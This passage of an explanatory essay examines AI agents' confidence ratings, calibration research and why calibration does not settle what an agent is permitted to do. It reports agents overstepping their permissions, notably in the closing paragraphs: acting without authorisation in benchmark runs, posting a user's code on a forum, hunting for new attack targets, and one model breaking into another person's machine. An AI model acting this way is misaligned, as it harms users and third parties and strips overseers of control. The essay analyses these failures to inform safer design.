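GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses a similar arrangement for much smaller decisions. Its agents label, assign or close issues (bug reports and requests), and rate their confidence in each change as high, medium or low. By default, high-confidence changes take effect without review. This default seems reasonable because a wrong label is easy to correct. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* warns that approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can bypass them, and tells customers to use permissions to control what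 an agent may do.

Cognition's coding agent, Devin, uses its confidence in a task to decide when to consult the user. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the agent rates its confidence green, yellow or red, and asks clarifying questions when the rating isn't green. It waits for approval if it is unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeds. Cognition's documentation describes a default in which Devin waits 30 seconds for feedback before carrying on, so users have only that long to object, and silence counts as approval even if they are away from the screen.

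A safer design would check permission before confidence. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), the software first refuses anything that fixed rules forbid, however high its confidence score for its interpretation of the request. If the score is low, it asks a clarifying question. High-risk actions need confirmation even when the score is high, so only low-risk actions that have a high score and comply with the rules run immediately. A high score can therefore reduce the number of questions but can't expand what the agent is allowed to do.

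### How well the ratings predict success

Cognition reports that green-rated work was twice as likely as red-rated work to produce code that developers accepted. The rating is therefore useful for choosing tasks, but the ratio would be the same whether the success rates were 80 and 40 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. A customer deciding whether to skip review would need the actual rates.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives actual rates for 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent attempted each task, a second agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance it was correct.

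| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also only slightly better than guessing at telling successful attempts from failed ones. A successful attempt had a 51 to 58 per cent chance of getting a higher estimate than a failed one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking the second agent to look for bugs lowered its confidence by up to 15 percentage points, but the estimates were still too high on average.

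A statistical correction cut GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.01. But it keeps the attempts in the same order, which barely separates successes from failures, so most of the corrected estimates would have to be fairly close to the 35 per cent average. Hardly any would reach 0.9, so a product with that cutoff would send almost everything to a person. With the uncorrected scores, it would let work through mainly because the scores were too high.

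*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five sets of tasks it examined, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. The strongest models now in use are newer and complete many more tasks, so the gap between confidence and actual success may have narrowed.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence close to the eventual result of its task. In a simulated household, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. It mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It still found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a reviewer needs to know when deciding whether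 to skip checking a particular piece of work.

### Why calibration doesn't settle permission

An agent that could predict perfectly whether it would complete a task could still act without authorisation. In AuthorizationBench, agents completed the task in 6,327 runs and did something unauthorised in 19.1 per cent of them, about the same share as in all runs. A perfect forecast would have given every completed run a high score, including the one in which the agent fixed the error and posted the user's code on a forum.

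The agent could instead estimate the chance that an action is authorised, but its estimate can only be as good as the information it has. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for agents in companies, uses pairs of situations that look identical to the agent at first. The same request is authorised in one and prohibited in the other, depending on a record the agent hasn't yet read. If both versions are equally common, a perfectly calibrated agent would estimate a 50 per cent chance of authorisation in each, and could improve on this only by looking up the record. In the cancelled-job case, the agent could have checked who owned the job before trying to delete it.

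When no record exists, the user might tell a well-calibrated agent to go ahead whenever it is 95 per cent sure that they would agree. As with the finance director's invoice policy in the first section, the permission would come from that instruction, not from the score. But the user could give that permission only for their own files, because they aren't entitled to decide what happens to a colleague's files, however accurately the agent predicts what the user wants.

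### When developers want agents to ask

AI companies' guidance for their models addresses this problem but leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

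The document also ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's own rules down to users' requests, and gives the assistant's earlier messages no authority. By that standard, an agent doesn't gain permission to attack a target by writing "this target must be in scope". OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, directs the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if the user asks for them. But the agent that chose the job with the nearest name was using a test close to "most plausible", so the guidance works only if the agent recognises that the best match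 may not be good enough.

Both companies also want agents to complete tasks without unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI says in an explainer that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic lists asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, alongside refusing reasonable requests. One reason is approval fatigue. More elaborate ways of tracking uncertainty may also distract the agent. In the study of GPT-5.1 and four other models, average task success fell from 28.6 per cent with the simplest method to 27.0 per cent with the most detailed one.

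As a rough rule, an agent should ask the user before acting when the average time it would lose by guessing exceeds the time the user needs to answer. If answering takes one minute and the agent is 95 per cent sure, it should ask when a mistake would waste more than 20 minutes, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 minutes is an average loss of one minute. At 99 per cent, the threshold rises to 100 minutes. An agent that labels bug reports should therefore rarely ask, but one that is about to delete a job that has been running for two days should ask unless it is about 99.97 per cent sure, and few agents can justify that much confidence.

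This assumes the user reads the question. A user can easily say yes to "May I proceed?" without thinking, whereas "The closest match is job 4127, which belongs to Priya. Did you mean that one?" gives them the fact they need.

Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model's assigned target had shut down, and the model went looking for others. In replays, researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. When they replayed the moment it discovered that the target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command to stop didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into someone else's machine.
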